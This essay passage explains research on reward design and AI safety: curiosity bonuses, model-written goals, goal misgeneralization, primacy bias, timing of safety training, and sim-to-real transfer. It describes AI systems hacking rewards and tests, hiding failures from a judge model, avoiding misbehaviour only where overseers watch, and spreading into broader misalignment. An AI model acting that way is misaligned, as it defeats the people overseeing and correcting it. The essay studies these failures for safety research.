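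A coin toss shows what chance can do. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses the learner has seen. At a discount of 0.99, a learner that can toss the coin at every step collects

$$0.25 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^{2} + \dots) = \frac{0.25}{0.01} = 25.$$

On the obstacle course above, the coin would be worth more than circling and finishing combined. Researchers call this failure the "noisy TV" problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing random static. The agent can never predict the next picture, so the bonus never fades and the agent keeps watching.

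Burda and colleagues observed a real case in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers had the game repeat the previous action at random. An agent at a doorway therefore couldn't be sure whether its next step would take it into the next room. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400 points on average, against 2,497 for a similar agent without any curiosity bonus and 4,753 for an average human player.

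Their remedy, random network distillation, changes what the learner has to predict. The program creates a neural network with random weights and never trains it. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output for each picture on the screen, and its error is the bonus:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat{f}(x_t) - f(x_t) \rVert^{2}$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the current picture, $f$ is the fixed random network and $\hat{f}$ is the one that learns. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same picture, so its output does not depend on chance. The error is high for unfamiliar pictures and falls as similar ones come up again. An agent with this bonus averaged 8,152 points, and the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. However, a screen that kept showing pictures unlike any before could still generate a bonus.

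*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) refines the method by replacing the fixed output with one drawn from a normal distribution. The change is meant to make the bonus more consistent and to allow a mathematical analysis of how it converges. The analysis assumes that different states have independent distributions, which may not hold for states that look alike.

Another solution is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error. A coin would then soon stop producing reward, because the learner can't get any better at predicting it. Burda and colleagues think measuring improvement takes too much computation at large scale. Designers can also count how often the learner has been in each state and give a smaller reward for each visit, for instance $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th, which makes the reward for the hundredth visit a tenth of the reward for the first. Baker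 and colleagues tried a bonus like this in the hide-and-seek world. The agent moved the boxes around a great deal when the program counted only their positions, but much less when it also counted their rotation and speed. The designers had to choose by hand what was worth exploring, which is much of the work that curiosity was supposed to save them.

### Curiosity and danger

Random network distillation solved the doorway problem, but once the agents that used it had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept returning to objects that could kill them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game.

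They suggest that dangerous situations remain novel because they are hard to reach and stay in. An agent that has spent a hundred hours in safe corridors may have spent only a few minutes next to a skull, so it still gets a bonus for being near one. In one episode they analysed, the bonus jumped when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and when it lost a life.

The way they handled "game over" probably adds to the effect. They stopped counting game points there, to prevent the endless restarts described above, but let the curiosity bonus carry on into the next game. They compare the agent to a player who risks a difficult jump to reach a secret room. If every future reward ended with the game, the player would be too cautious to try. In tests with curiosity alone, agents explored more rooms when the bonus carried on. But it also meant that an agent lost little by dying once it had collected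 the points within its reach.

This behaviour is harmless in a game, but on a physical robot the same bonus could favour the top of a staircase or the edge of a hot stove, for the same reason that it favoured the skull. Designers can add a penalty for damage, but they have to balance it against a bonus that changes throughout training. The penalty must be large enough to protect the learner without stopping it from exploring.

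Dupoux and colleagues compare such failures to addiction and self-harm in animals, which can keep triggering an internal signal without getting the benefit that it used to indicate. The agent in the doorway fits this description closely, because it kept getting prediction error, which usually means that there is something to learn, but learned nothing from it. The comparison with self-harm is looser, because the agent at the skull had no pain signal to override and lost only some future reward. Dupoux and colleagues offer an analogy rather than experimental evidence, but it deserves attention because their own design could have a similar problem. System M is fixed, so if its internal rewards suit the simulated worlds where the machine evolved but not the place where people later use it, the machine cannot unlearn them. Someone would have to notice the mismatch and change the controller.

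### Goals that a model writes

Bolouri and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, went further and let language models write the rewards themselves. Their system, Habitats, keeps a population of pairs, each consisting of a reward and a policy trained to maximise it. The population changes from one generation to the next:

1. The system trains a new policy from scratch for each new reward.
2. It tests every policy under every reward in the population.
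3. It keeps a pair only if the policy beats all the others on its own reward and also does better than random actions.
4. A language model called the Planner looks at the results. It chooses up to three surviving rewards as parents, or none, and describes in words what the next reward should encourage.
5. A second model, the Mutator, turns that description into a short Python program. The system checks that the program runs and then adds it to the population.

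If $F[k,i]$ is the score of policy $k$ under reward $i$, the rule for survival in step 3 is:

$$F[i,i] = \max_k F[k,i] \qquad \text{and} \qquad F[i,i] > F[\text{random},i]$$

For example, one reward might be given for running and another for jumping. If the policy trained to run scores 40 under the jumping reward and the policy trained to jump scores 35, the system drops the jumping reward and its policy. Something similar happened in a simulated card game, where a policy trained on arithmetic patterns did so well under other rewards that it displaced several specialist policies. The Planner then requested new kinds of reward, and the variety recovered.

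Habitats produced behaviour that nobody had specified. A simulated cheetah learned to gallop backwards, and the card game acquired rules about prime numbers and divisibility. The final populations scored 1.8 times as high on a measure of how much the policies differ as those of a version without the Planner. The behaviours were also useful. The researchers trained a controller to switch between 15 saved policies from the card game on ten new tasks. After 10,000 episodes, it won about 62% of comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000.

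The survival rule tests whether a goal can be learned but not whether anyone would want a machine to have it. The Mutator's instructions even tell it to disregard the environment's usual aims, such as winning. This is harmless when the result is a backward gallop, but a system that acted on the internet could learn a goal that meets the same criteria and that its developers would have rejected.

Habitats has one advantage over a learner whose goals are spread across the weights of a neural network, which is that each reward is a program a person can read. The Mutator has to keep the program simple and explain its purpose in comments. However, reading the program will not always reveal what a policy will do with it. For example, the reward for the obstacle course would fit on two lines, with nothing in them about circling.

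More advanced models may also write a wider range of goals. In the card game, Gemini 4 Argon produced populations 62% more varied than those of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash produced less variety than 3.5 Flash.

In a responsible-use statement, Bolouri and colleagues warn that automated goal-writing outside controlled simulations could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in evaluation and weaken human oversight. They ran their own experiments in isolated simulations and saved the code and records of each run. For real-world use, they call for isolation, restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to halt the system and undo its changes. The experiments did not test whether these sensible safeguards would work, and the ten new tasks measured the usefulness of the behaviours but not their safety.

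A model that scores behaviour, such as SIMA 2's Gemini judge, can also go wrong. Suppose a judge watches videos of a robot and wrongly passes 1% of its failed attempts, those in which the robot's arm hides the object from the camera. Training rewards these attempts, so the robot will hide the object more often. Once half of its failures look like this, the judge passes half of them. The judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards, because training changes the behaviour it has to judge.

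### Whether feedback can repair the reward

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that people can correct a faulty reward as they go along. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they said agents that interact continuously with the world could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust, and user feedback could refine the reward function. They also argued that the slowness of real processes, such as medical studies, would hold back reckless progress.

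User feedback could stop the learner on the obstacle course from circling. Suppose users take away 1 point whenever they catch it completing a circle. If they catch a fraction $p$ of the circles, each one is worth $1 - p$ on average, and the value of circling falls to about $9.5 \times (1 - p)$. Finishing the course becomes the better choice once $p$ is above about 0.23. Catching one circle in four would therefore be enough, and with a harsher penalty users could catch far fewer.

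But if nobody is watching one corner of the course, $p$ is zero there and a penalty of any size has no effect. Training will then favour circling in that corner. The learner will avoid circling only where the users can see it, although they meant to teach it not to circle at all. An approval score has the same weakness, because a system can raise it by serving the user well or by hiding its mistakes.

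Byrnes considers this part of the problem unsolved. In his discussion with readers, he stresses that he, Silver and Sutton all have in mind a future system whose behavioural tendencies come entirely or almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Today's language models get most of theirs from human text. He expects a system shaped by such rewards to be "sociopathic" and to cooperate with people only as long as it benefits from doing so. He thinks it makes little difference whether the system reasons explicitly about the reward signal or comes to treat ruthless behaviour as normal.

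The best reply to Byrnes comes partly from his own comments. He expects the usual cycle of finding a fault and correcting the reward to keep working for models like o3. He argues that if training can teach a model that a correct answer in mathematics is good, the same method can teach it that flagrant lying is bad. He also points out that situations don't stay unfamiliar for long to a system that keeps learning, because each new experience becomes training data. One of his readers suspects that developers will have to solve much of reward hacking before they can reach extreme capabilities. If so, they would gain the tools for making systems safe along with the capabilities that make them dangerous.

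This reply is convincing for mistakes that people can see and reverse. Byrnes names irreversible actions and situations the system deliberately avoids exploring as two exceptions. Another reader expects corrections to work in every case developers test but fail in a more extreme one. A third asks what happens if the system's circumstances change faster than people can edit its reward.

A simulated world makes the first exception much less serious, since developers can undo almost anything that happens inside it. But it also lets learning run faster than real-world processes allow, which removes the brake that Silver and Sutton expect those processes to provide. The hide-and-seek players got through about 132 million games in 34 hours. No group of users could rate them all, and if a second model does the rating, the reward will miss whatever that model misses. A blank-start learner may have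 no users during its early training, and it cannot yet understand an explanation of what it did wrong. Correction then depends on developers noticing a fault and rewriting the reward, and a fault can be as hard to notice as a slight increase in how far the boxes move.

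## What early learning carries into later use

Even a faultless reward does not fully determine which goals a learner acquires in training. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training world earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour the intended one. The difference appears only when the world changes, as it does when the learner moves on to harder tasks or leaves the simulation.

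### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this failure in several video games. In goal misgeneralisation, a learner keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. The paper's best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A program generates the levels, so the learner can't succeed by memorising a route. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

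The trained agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places the agent could reach, it still moved skilfully through the level but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. It behaved as if it had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin.

This agent scored badly on a correct reward, so it was not reward hacking, which means scoring well on a faulty one. Langosco and colleagues consider failures like this agent's potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about much worse situations than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause.

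They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. When they did this in just 2% of training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and a larger share helped further. It may seem surprising that so few levels were enough. Suppose that an agent that always runs right hits a randomly placed coin by accident half the time. Its average score per level is then

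$$10 \times (0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.5) = 9.9,$$

compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin. The difference is only 1%, but training can act on it over millions of steps. With every coin at the right-hand end, both agents score 10 and there is no difference to act on.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment with a different kind of variation, in which coins were spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level. This was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a little variation does not always work. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese could appear in a wider area around the corner, the mouse did better with cheese elsewhere, but it still relied on location until the area was quite large.

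Developers also have to know what to vary. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had given it no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered.

In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This is directly relevant to agents that learn through a curriculum, because a habit that is useful when resources are scarce early on can persist as a goal once they are plentiful.

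Reading an agent's internal estimates may not reveal such a goal either. Like DreamerV3, the CoinRun agent had an actor and a critic. The critic gave high estimates of future reward at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an auditor who relied on it would have expected the agent to stop there, but the actor ran straight through the wall in all 114 cases.

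To separate a wrong goal from mere confusion, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, $\tau$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some goal, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability if the system is a device that follows a rule without pursuing a goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck after starting from a new place, the probability was 0.07. The method needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large worlds.

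If developers already have examples of a new situation, the learner can train on them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent pursued the coin correctly after it continued to learn in levels with moved coins, without any information about reward. This approach helps only with changes that developers foresee.

### Early experience that lasts

Whether developers can correct a wrong lesson later depends partly on how much the network can still change. If doctors remove a child's cataract too late, the eye can stay weak permanently. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in neural networks that recognise objects in pictures.

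In one experiment, researchers blurred the pictures during the first part of a neural network's training by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained the network on clear pictures for another 160 epochs, or passes through the data. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up with as much as three times the error of one trained on clear pictures from the start. In a second experiment, they blurred the pictures for 40 epochs at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it came around epoch 30, while the network was learning fast, and little or none once learning had levelled off.

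The kind of deficit also mattered. Networks that first trained on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels recovered quickly. Pure noise did lasting damage, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about real pictures from noise, but wrongly learns from blur that they have no fine detail. Deeper networks were damaged more. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) extends the finding to networks that combine input from two sensors. A temporary deficit permanently impaired these networks too, and the impairment was again more severe in deeper ones.

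A simulated world with crude graphics resembles the blurred pictures, so a robot that trains there for too long might never make full use of a real camera. It might miss a hairline crack in a glass, for example. Shuffling the labels is more like changing the rules, and that result suggests that retraining the robot to leave certain objects alone might be easier than teaching it to see details it had learned to ignore. But these networks sorted pictures and did not act, so the comparison is only suggestive.

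In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found lasting effects in systems that do act. They define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit to early experience in a way that damages later learning. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, and the program updated its network 100,000 times on these alone. Normal training then resumed, but the robot still had not recovered after almost a million new data points.

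No developer would train a robot this way on purpose, but milder versions occur in practice. Many systems store their experience and train on it repeatedly, so the earliest experience gets the most use. When the researchers made nine updates per step of experience instead of the usual one, the robot also performed poorly. They then gave its stored experience to an untrained agent, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The experience was enough to learn the task from, but the robot could no longer learn it.

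Their remedy is to reset part or all of the network from time to time while keeping the stored experience. On simulated movement tasks, this raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762. The reset wipes out learned behaviour, which the agent then relearns from its stored experience. Any caution it learned early would therefore return only if the experiences that taught it were still stored. One of the algorithms kept only the latest 100,000 steps, so those early experiences could be lost.

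The bias also affects language models. According to *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025), a model that overfits early in fine-tuning produces worse answers, which become worse training data for its next round.

Larger networks may be less vulnerable. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, compared networks that started on the target task with networks that started on something else, and measured the gap that remained after long training on the target:

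$$\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N) = \lim_{t \to \infty}\big[\,\ell(\theta_{\text{ood}}^{(N)}(t)) - \ell(\theta_{\text{tgt}}^{(N)}(t))\,\big]$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of weights, $\ell$ is the error on the target task and $t$ is the number of training steps. The first term is for the network that started on another task, and the second is for the one that started on the target task. A positive gap means the early training did lasting harm.

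Early training on pictures with random labels greatly hindered new learning in small networks but hardly affected it in big ones. Networks of all sizes later did badly on the random labels, so a test that looked only for the old behaviour would have missed the lasting effect on the small networks.

Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at predicting English than models that started on English. The latter also saw more English in total, which may explain part of the difference. The gap remained in the larger models, perhaps because they also had more data to learn.

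### Later training can erase lessons or fail to teach them

Early lessons can also disappear. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in a network that also resists change. They first trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then continued with reinforcement learning, which gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

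One measure was how many problems the network could solve at least once in several attempts. Training on the rare digits raised this number at first, but prolonged training lowered it because the network forgot the common ones. Networks that started reinforcement learning with random weights did not show this decline. The more uneven the early training had been, the fewer weights changed during reinforcement learning and the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

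Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of easy and hard problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones, while long training on hard problems made the models forget how to solve easy ones. A pretrained learner in a simulated world could therefore be slow to learn about a rare danger, and enough training on that danger could make it lose safe habits it already had. Even harmless fine-tuning, such as on mathematics problems, can weaken a language model's safe behaviour.

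Forgetting is different from loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with a long series of simple tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores on new tasks would mean the network was learning less well. Networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

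Reinforcement learning had the same problem. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With a standard algorithm, the ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the floor stayed the same, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, and by then most of the units in its network had stopped doing anything useful.

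Two changes largely prevented this: a penalty on large weights, and continual backpropagation, a training method that keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values. The causes are still under study. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two mechanisms and a remedy that gives less weight to some training samples.

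Loss of plasticity matters for safety because people may assume they can always teach a system about a new danger later. The ant's network kept receiving updates but stopped learning to walk. A system can lose the ability to improve before it has learned to behave well. Keeping it plastic avoids this but also lets its safe habits change. A system that learns throughout its life, as Sutton's Oak Lab intends, would therefore need safety training and tests for as long as it operates.

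### When to teach safety

The best time to teach a model safety depends on whether later training erases early lessons. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this timing in language models with 1.7 billion weights.

The researchers trained models that first saw safety material at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through, 60% of the way through, or never. Until then, the models saw only text that a filter had classed as safe. The safety material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusing a harmful request and, in some runs, tags that marked harmful text.

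With ordinary text generation, the models that started safety training 20% or 60% of the way through were the safest. The model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe before any further training. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on mathematics problems, the model that started at 20% retained its safety best. But when they used the tags to steer the model away from harmful text as it wrote, starting safety training at the beginning worked best.

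Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general understanding of language and the world before safety training can teach it more than shallow rules. They have not tested this explanation. Models that began safety training later were also trained on less safety material, though models trained on more of it were not always safer.

The suggestion is plausible for a blank-start learner, because it cannot learn to avoid hurting people before it can tell a person from furniture. A world without hazards might also be a poor place to learn about safety, since the model that saw only safe text did so badly. Both points extend results about text to learners that act, so neither is established for simulated childhoods.

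There is also evidence that early attitudes survive later safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes language models whose pretraining text contained different accounts of AI. All of them then went through the same training to make them safe and helpful, which included 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety. Afterwards, the models pretrained on favourable accounts of AI still behaved better than the baseline models.

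Developers can introduce material early in training and return to it later. Harwani and Zheng tested this with a method they call Exposure Therapy, which mixes material from the second half of training into the whole of it. In 30% of updates, they replaced the ordinary material with English from a sample one tenth the size of the later English data. Their billion-weight models then learned English better in every combination they tried, and also did better overall. A similar mixture of ordinary practice and safety lessons is worth testing in simulated worlds, where developers can choose how often a hazard appears. The learner would start learning about safety early and get further practice once it understood more.

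### When a bad habit spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking during training had led to wider misbehaviour in a language model, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. This makes early reward hacking more serious, because a developer who closes a loophole may not remove the other effects of having rewarded its use.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a later, separate experiment in which researchers gave a language model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass them by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. For comparison, the researchers trained other models in a version of the environment with these loopholes closed.

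Researchers tested whether a model's beliefs about reward hacking affected how far its misbehaviour spread. If the model came to see hacking as acceptable, it might hack the tests without becoming worse in other ways. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. One retold the story of an AI agent that kept driving a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race. The training did not prevent the wider misalignment.

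The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, a method from the Anthropic study in which the training instructions permit the model to exploit the tests. The two methods have the same aim, but the prompt applies to the task at hand, while the documents are meant to change how the model views hacking in general. Neither fixes the faulty reward, so developers still have to close the loopholes.

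A blank-start learner may respond differently from a pretrained model when rewarded for cheating. A pretrained model's training text includes a great deal about people who cheat, and the model probably associates cheating with lying, sabotage and other misconduct, so rewarding one could strengthen the others. *Alignment Pretraining* makes this more plausible, since it found that descriptions of AI in the training text affected how the models behaved.

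The hide-and-seek players that rode on boxes had no such associations, because nothing in their world connected this way of moving with dishonesty. A blank-start learner is therefore probably less likely to develop the broad misconduct seen in language models. It could still learn something general from its exploits, such as that it is useful to look for places where the physics behaves oddly. It would also have no idea that its designers disapproved. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of learner directly, so the difference remains a hypothesis.

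### From simulation to reality

A learner can bring exactly the right skill out of a simulation and still do harm, because the simulation put the wrong price on a mistake. Suppose that a robot has to grasp an object. The task pays 10 and each step costs 1. A fast grasp takes 5 steps and breaks the object 10% of the time, while a slow grasp takes 8 steps and breaks it 1% of the time. If a breakage costs $c$, the two grasps are worth

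$$V_{\text{fast}} = 10 - 5 - 0.10\,c, \qquad V_{\text{slow}} = 10 - 8 - 0.01\,c.$$

In a simulation where broken objects reappear and the robot receives no penalty, $c$ is 0. The fast grasp is worth 5 and the slow one 2, so the robot learns to grasp fast. If the penalty for a breakage is 50 in reality, the fast grasp is worth 0 and the slow one 1.5. The robot has learned the wrong grasp even though the simulator predicted every movement and breakage correctly. The slow grasp is better when the penalty is more than about 33.

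Setting the simulated penalty for a breakage to 50, as in the real world, solves this only if simulated objects break as easily as real ones. Suppose they are too tough, and the fast grasp breaks only 5% of them. Its simulated value is then $5 - 0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$, which is more than the slow grasp's 1.5. The robot will again learn to grasp fast, this time because the simulated physics is wrong.

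Developers can guard against such errors by training the robot in many versions of the world, with different object weights, surfaces, lighting and camera positions. For example, the fast grasp might break 5% of objects in half of the worlds and 15% in the other half. If the robot cannot tell which kind of world it is in, the average breakage is 10%, which makes the fast grasp worth 0, so the robot learns to grasp slowly.

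If the robot can tell brittle objects from tough ones, it will do better still by grasping only the tough ones fast, but it needs a cue that also works in reality. If all the brittle objects in the simulation happen to be blue, the robot may learn to be careful with blue objects and then break a clear glass. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, and the developers would have to vary colour independently of brittleness. Variation also fails if the real world lies outside the simulated range, for example because every simulated object is too tough.

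Another remedy is an explicit cost limit. Instead of putting a price on each breakage, the developers tell the training program to maximise reward while keeping expected breakages below a set level:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{breakages per grasp}] \le d.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of the policy $\pi$, as before, and $d$ is the limit. When the job becomes more urgent, a fixed price deters breakages less, but the limit stays just as strict. Suppose the pay for the task and the cost of each step both triple. With breakages still priced at 50, the fast grasp is worth $30 - 15 - 5 = 10$ and the slow one $30 - 24 - 0.5 = 5.5$, so the robot goes back to grasping fast. A limit of 2% would still prevent it from always using the fast grasp.

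It would not rule out the fast grasp completely, however. If the robot uses it for a fraction $m$ of objects, the limit requires

$$0.10\,m + 0.01\,(1 - m) \le 0.02, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad m \le \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

The robot could therefore grasp one in every nine objects quickly and still meet the limit. If some objects are irreplaceable, they need their own stricter limit. The training program counts breakages in the simulator, so a robot that stays within the limit there may exceed it in reality.

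A small number of real trials can detect a large error. A grasp that breaks 10% of objects has about a 4% chance of getting through 30 trials without a breakage. Ruling out a 1% breakage rate with similar confidence takes about 300 trials in a row without a breakage. Developers therefore depend on the simulator most when accidents are rare.

The company World Labs claims in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that robots trained entirely in varied simulations could carry out complex handling tasks on real hardware and work reliably for hours. Its system records a real task, including the robot, surroundings, objects and demonstrations, and rebuilds it as a simulation. It then generates thousands of variations in appearance, clutter, physics and camera position. The company also reports that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better in reality and where they would fail.

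These are a company's claims about its own technology, but they are encouraging for developers who know where a robot will work. They are less relevant to a system that learns in an invented world. World Labs says its robots need no real-world training data, yet it builds the simulation from measurements and demonstrations of the real task. A blank-start learner that leaves its simulation for an unfamiliar place would not have trained in a simulation matched to that place. A simulator that ranks policies correctly can identify the slow grasp as safer than the fast one, but a developer with a 2% limit also needs to know whether the slow grasp breaks 1% of real objects or 3%.

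## Whether an AI can be raised to have good values

If early training can have lasting effects on a network, developers might use it to teach good values. Children often come to share many of the values of the people who raise them. Some AI researchers hope that a learner taught by patient caregivers in a virtual world will acquire human values too, without anyone having to specify those values in a reward function.

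### The virtual preschool

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was an early advocate of this idea. IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008) describes his plan to raise young AI systems in virtual worlds, which would spare developers constant trouble with sensors and motors. Bugaj and Goertzel's *AGI Preschool* (2009) concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person. It proposes a class of virtual environments modelled loosely on preschools, where teachers would both instruct and evaluate early-stage systems. Turing's conversation test is a poor fit for such beginners because, as a *Paper Summary* of the proposal points out, it requires an adult's knowledge.

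In *Raising AI*, Bieger et al. (2014) distinguish the intelligence a system could eventually reach from what it has reached so far. A human baby has great potential but fails at the simplest tasks, and its upbringing largely determines how much of that potential it realises.

Bugaj and Goertzel wanted an AI's upbringing to shape its character as well as its skills. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, they asked how people could treat an early-stage AI ethically while teaching it to be ethical. They answered in part that the AI should act on a coherent system of principles and encounter examples of them in its own experience. A caregiver who tells the AI not to lie and then tricks it during a test would undermine the lesson.

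Goertzel thinks of a machine's progress in stages like those the psychologist Jean Piaget described in children, from infancy through concrete thinking to abstract reasoning. In a 2008 paper, he and Bugaj extended the scheme to ethics, drawing on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral reasoning and Carol Gilligan's work on care. Their main hypothesis was that a machine would advance through the ethical stages by combining reasoning under uncertainty with the simulation of situations.

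BIGAI has similar hopes for Tong Tong, its virtual girl. In a *Science* article that apicciano reproduces, BIGAI's director Zhu Songchun treats values as a basic part of an agent, alongside its cognitive architecture and its ability to understand and affect its surroundings. His Tong Test covers values as well as abilities, for example how an agent responds to a crying baby on the floor.

To keep such agents safe, the article suggests that an agent able to model other minds could follow the golden rule. It also suggests starting agents in a "cage" and gradually loosening the limits on their capabilities and values as they prove safe and controllable. Zhu compares this with letting autonomous vehicles drive only on certain roads.

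Giving a machine permission to do more only gradually is ordinary caution, and it would make sense even if the machine were nothing like a child. The golden rule is more doubtful because it works best between beings that want similar things. If developers reset a learner every few minutes and it has no reason to mind, it could wrongly conclude that a person wouldn't mind being injured. Understanding other minds isn't enough either, since a con artist may understand a victim's feelings very well.

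### The detached lever

In his 2008 essay "The Detached Lever Fallacy", Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI safety, attacked the idea of raising a machine to be good. The name comes from a science fiction story in which the heroes capture an alien spaceship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain pries off the lever that turns this power on and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it.

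Yudkowsky argues that a loving upbringing affects children because evolution has given them brains that respond to love and cruelty in particular ways. A kitten raised in the same family would not learn to speak or share its toys, because it doesn't have a child's brain. People easily overlook the brain's role because nearly every child's brain responds in these ways. When two children turn out differently, the visible difference is often in how their parents treated them, so the treatment appears to be the whole cause.

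He makes the same point with animals that grow a thick coat in cold weather. Such an animal needs genes for growing fur, as well as a way to detect cold and connect it to fur growth. A conditional response therefore takes more machinery than an unconditional one. Similarly, a machine that becomes kind only if people raise it kindly would be harder to design than one that is kind regardless, so developers who relied on upbringing would still have to design values.

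A small calculation shows where the machinery comes in. Suppose that a learner can take a toy from a playmate, which is worth 1 to it. Its caregiver sees the theft with probability $p$ and frowns. If $w$ is how much the learner minds a frown, taking the toy is worth

$$V = 1 - wp.$$

For a child with $w = 3$, stealing stops being worthwhile once the caregiver notices more than a third of the thefts. A blank-start learner has $w = 0$ unless developers have built it to mind the caregiver's frown, so $V$ stays at 1 however attentive the caregiver is. Without that, the frown is only a pattern of pixels. Developers can connect it to the reward function, but the learner could then hack that reward like any other.

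### Whether the objection still holds

One reply is that although a program is not a child, its training environment still shapes what it becomes. This is true, and the language models that behaved better after training on favourable accounts of AI are evidence for it. But these results are compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because he disputes the assumption that a given experience will affect a machine as it would affect a child. Developers can still use experience to shape a system if they measure its effects instead of guessing them from how children develop. For example, they could test whether a language model benefits from training on children's books before morally complicated texts.

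Language models also weaken the objection in a way that was hard to foresee in 2008. A pretrained learner has processed a vast number of descriptions of people responding to praise, shame and kindness. Because this text connects frowns with wrongdoing, the learner might act from the start as if $w$ were above zero, copying some of the behaviour that the human machinery produces. Later fine-tuning can weaken that behaviour, so the learner may not keep it as reliably as a child would. The objection still applies fully to a blank-start learner, which has copied nothing from people.

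In an early essay, Goertzel proposed to instil values through "a combination of explicit programming and experiential teaching", rather than through upbringing alone. He also looked for value systems likely to survive when an AI modifies itself to become more intelligent. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) concede that no method is likely to guarantee that an advanced system will be friendly to humans, and they present their proposals as ways to improve the odds.

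### Building the missing drives

Steven Byrnes, who expects a system trained purely on reward to be ruthless, wants to find the machinery that Yudkowsky argues is missing. He divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, learns during a person's lifetime. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited circuits that steer this learning by producing something like a reward. He aims to work out which of these circuits make people care about one another, so that engineers could build a version of them into an AI.

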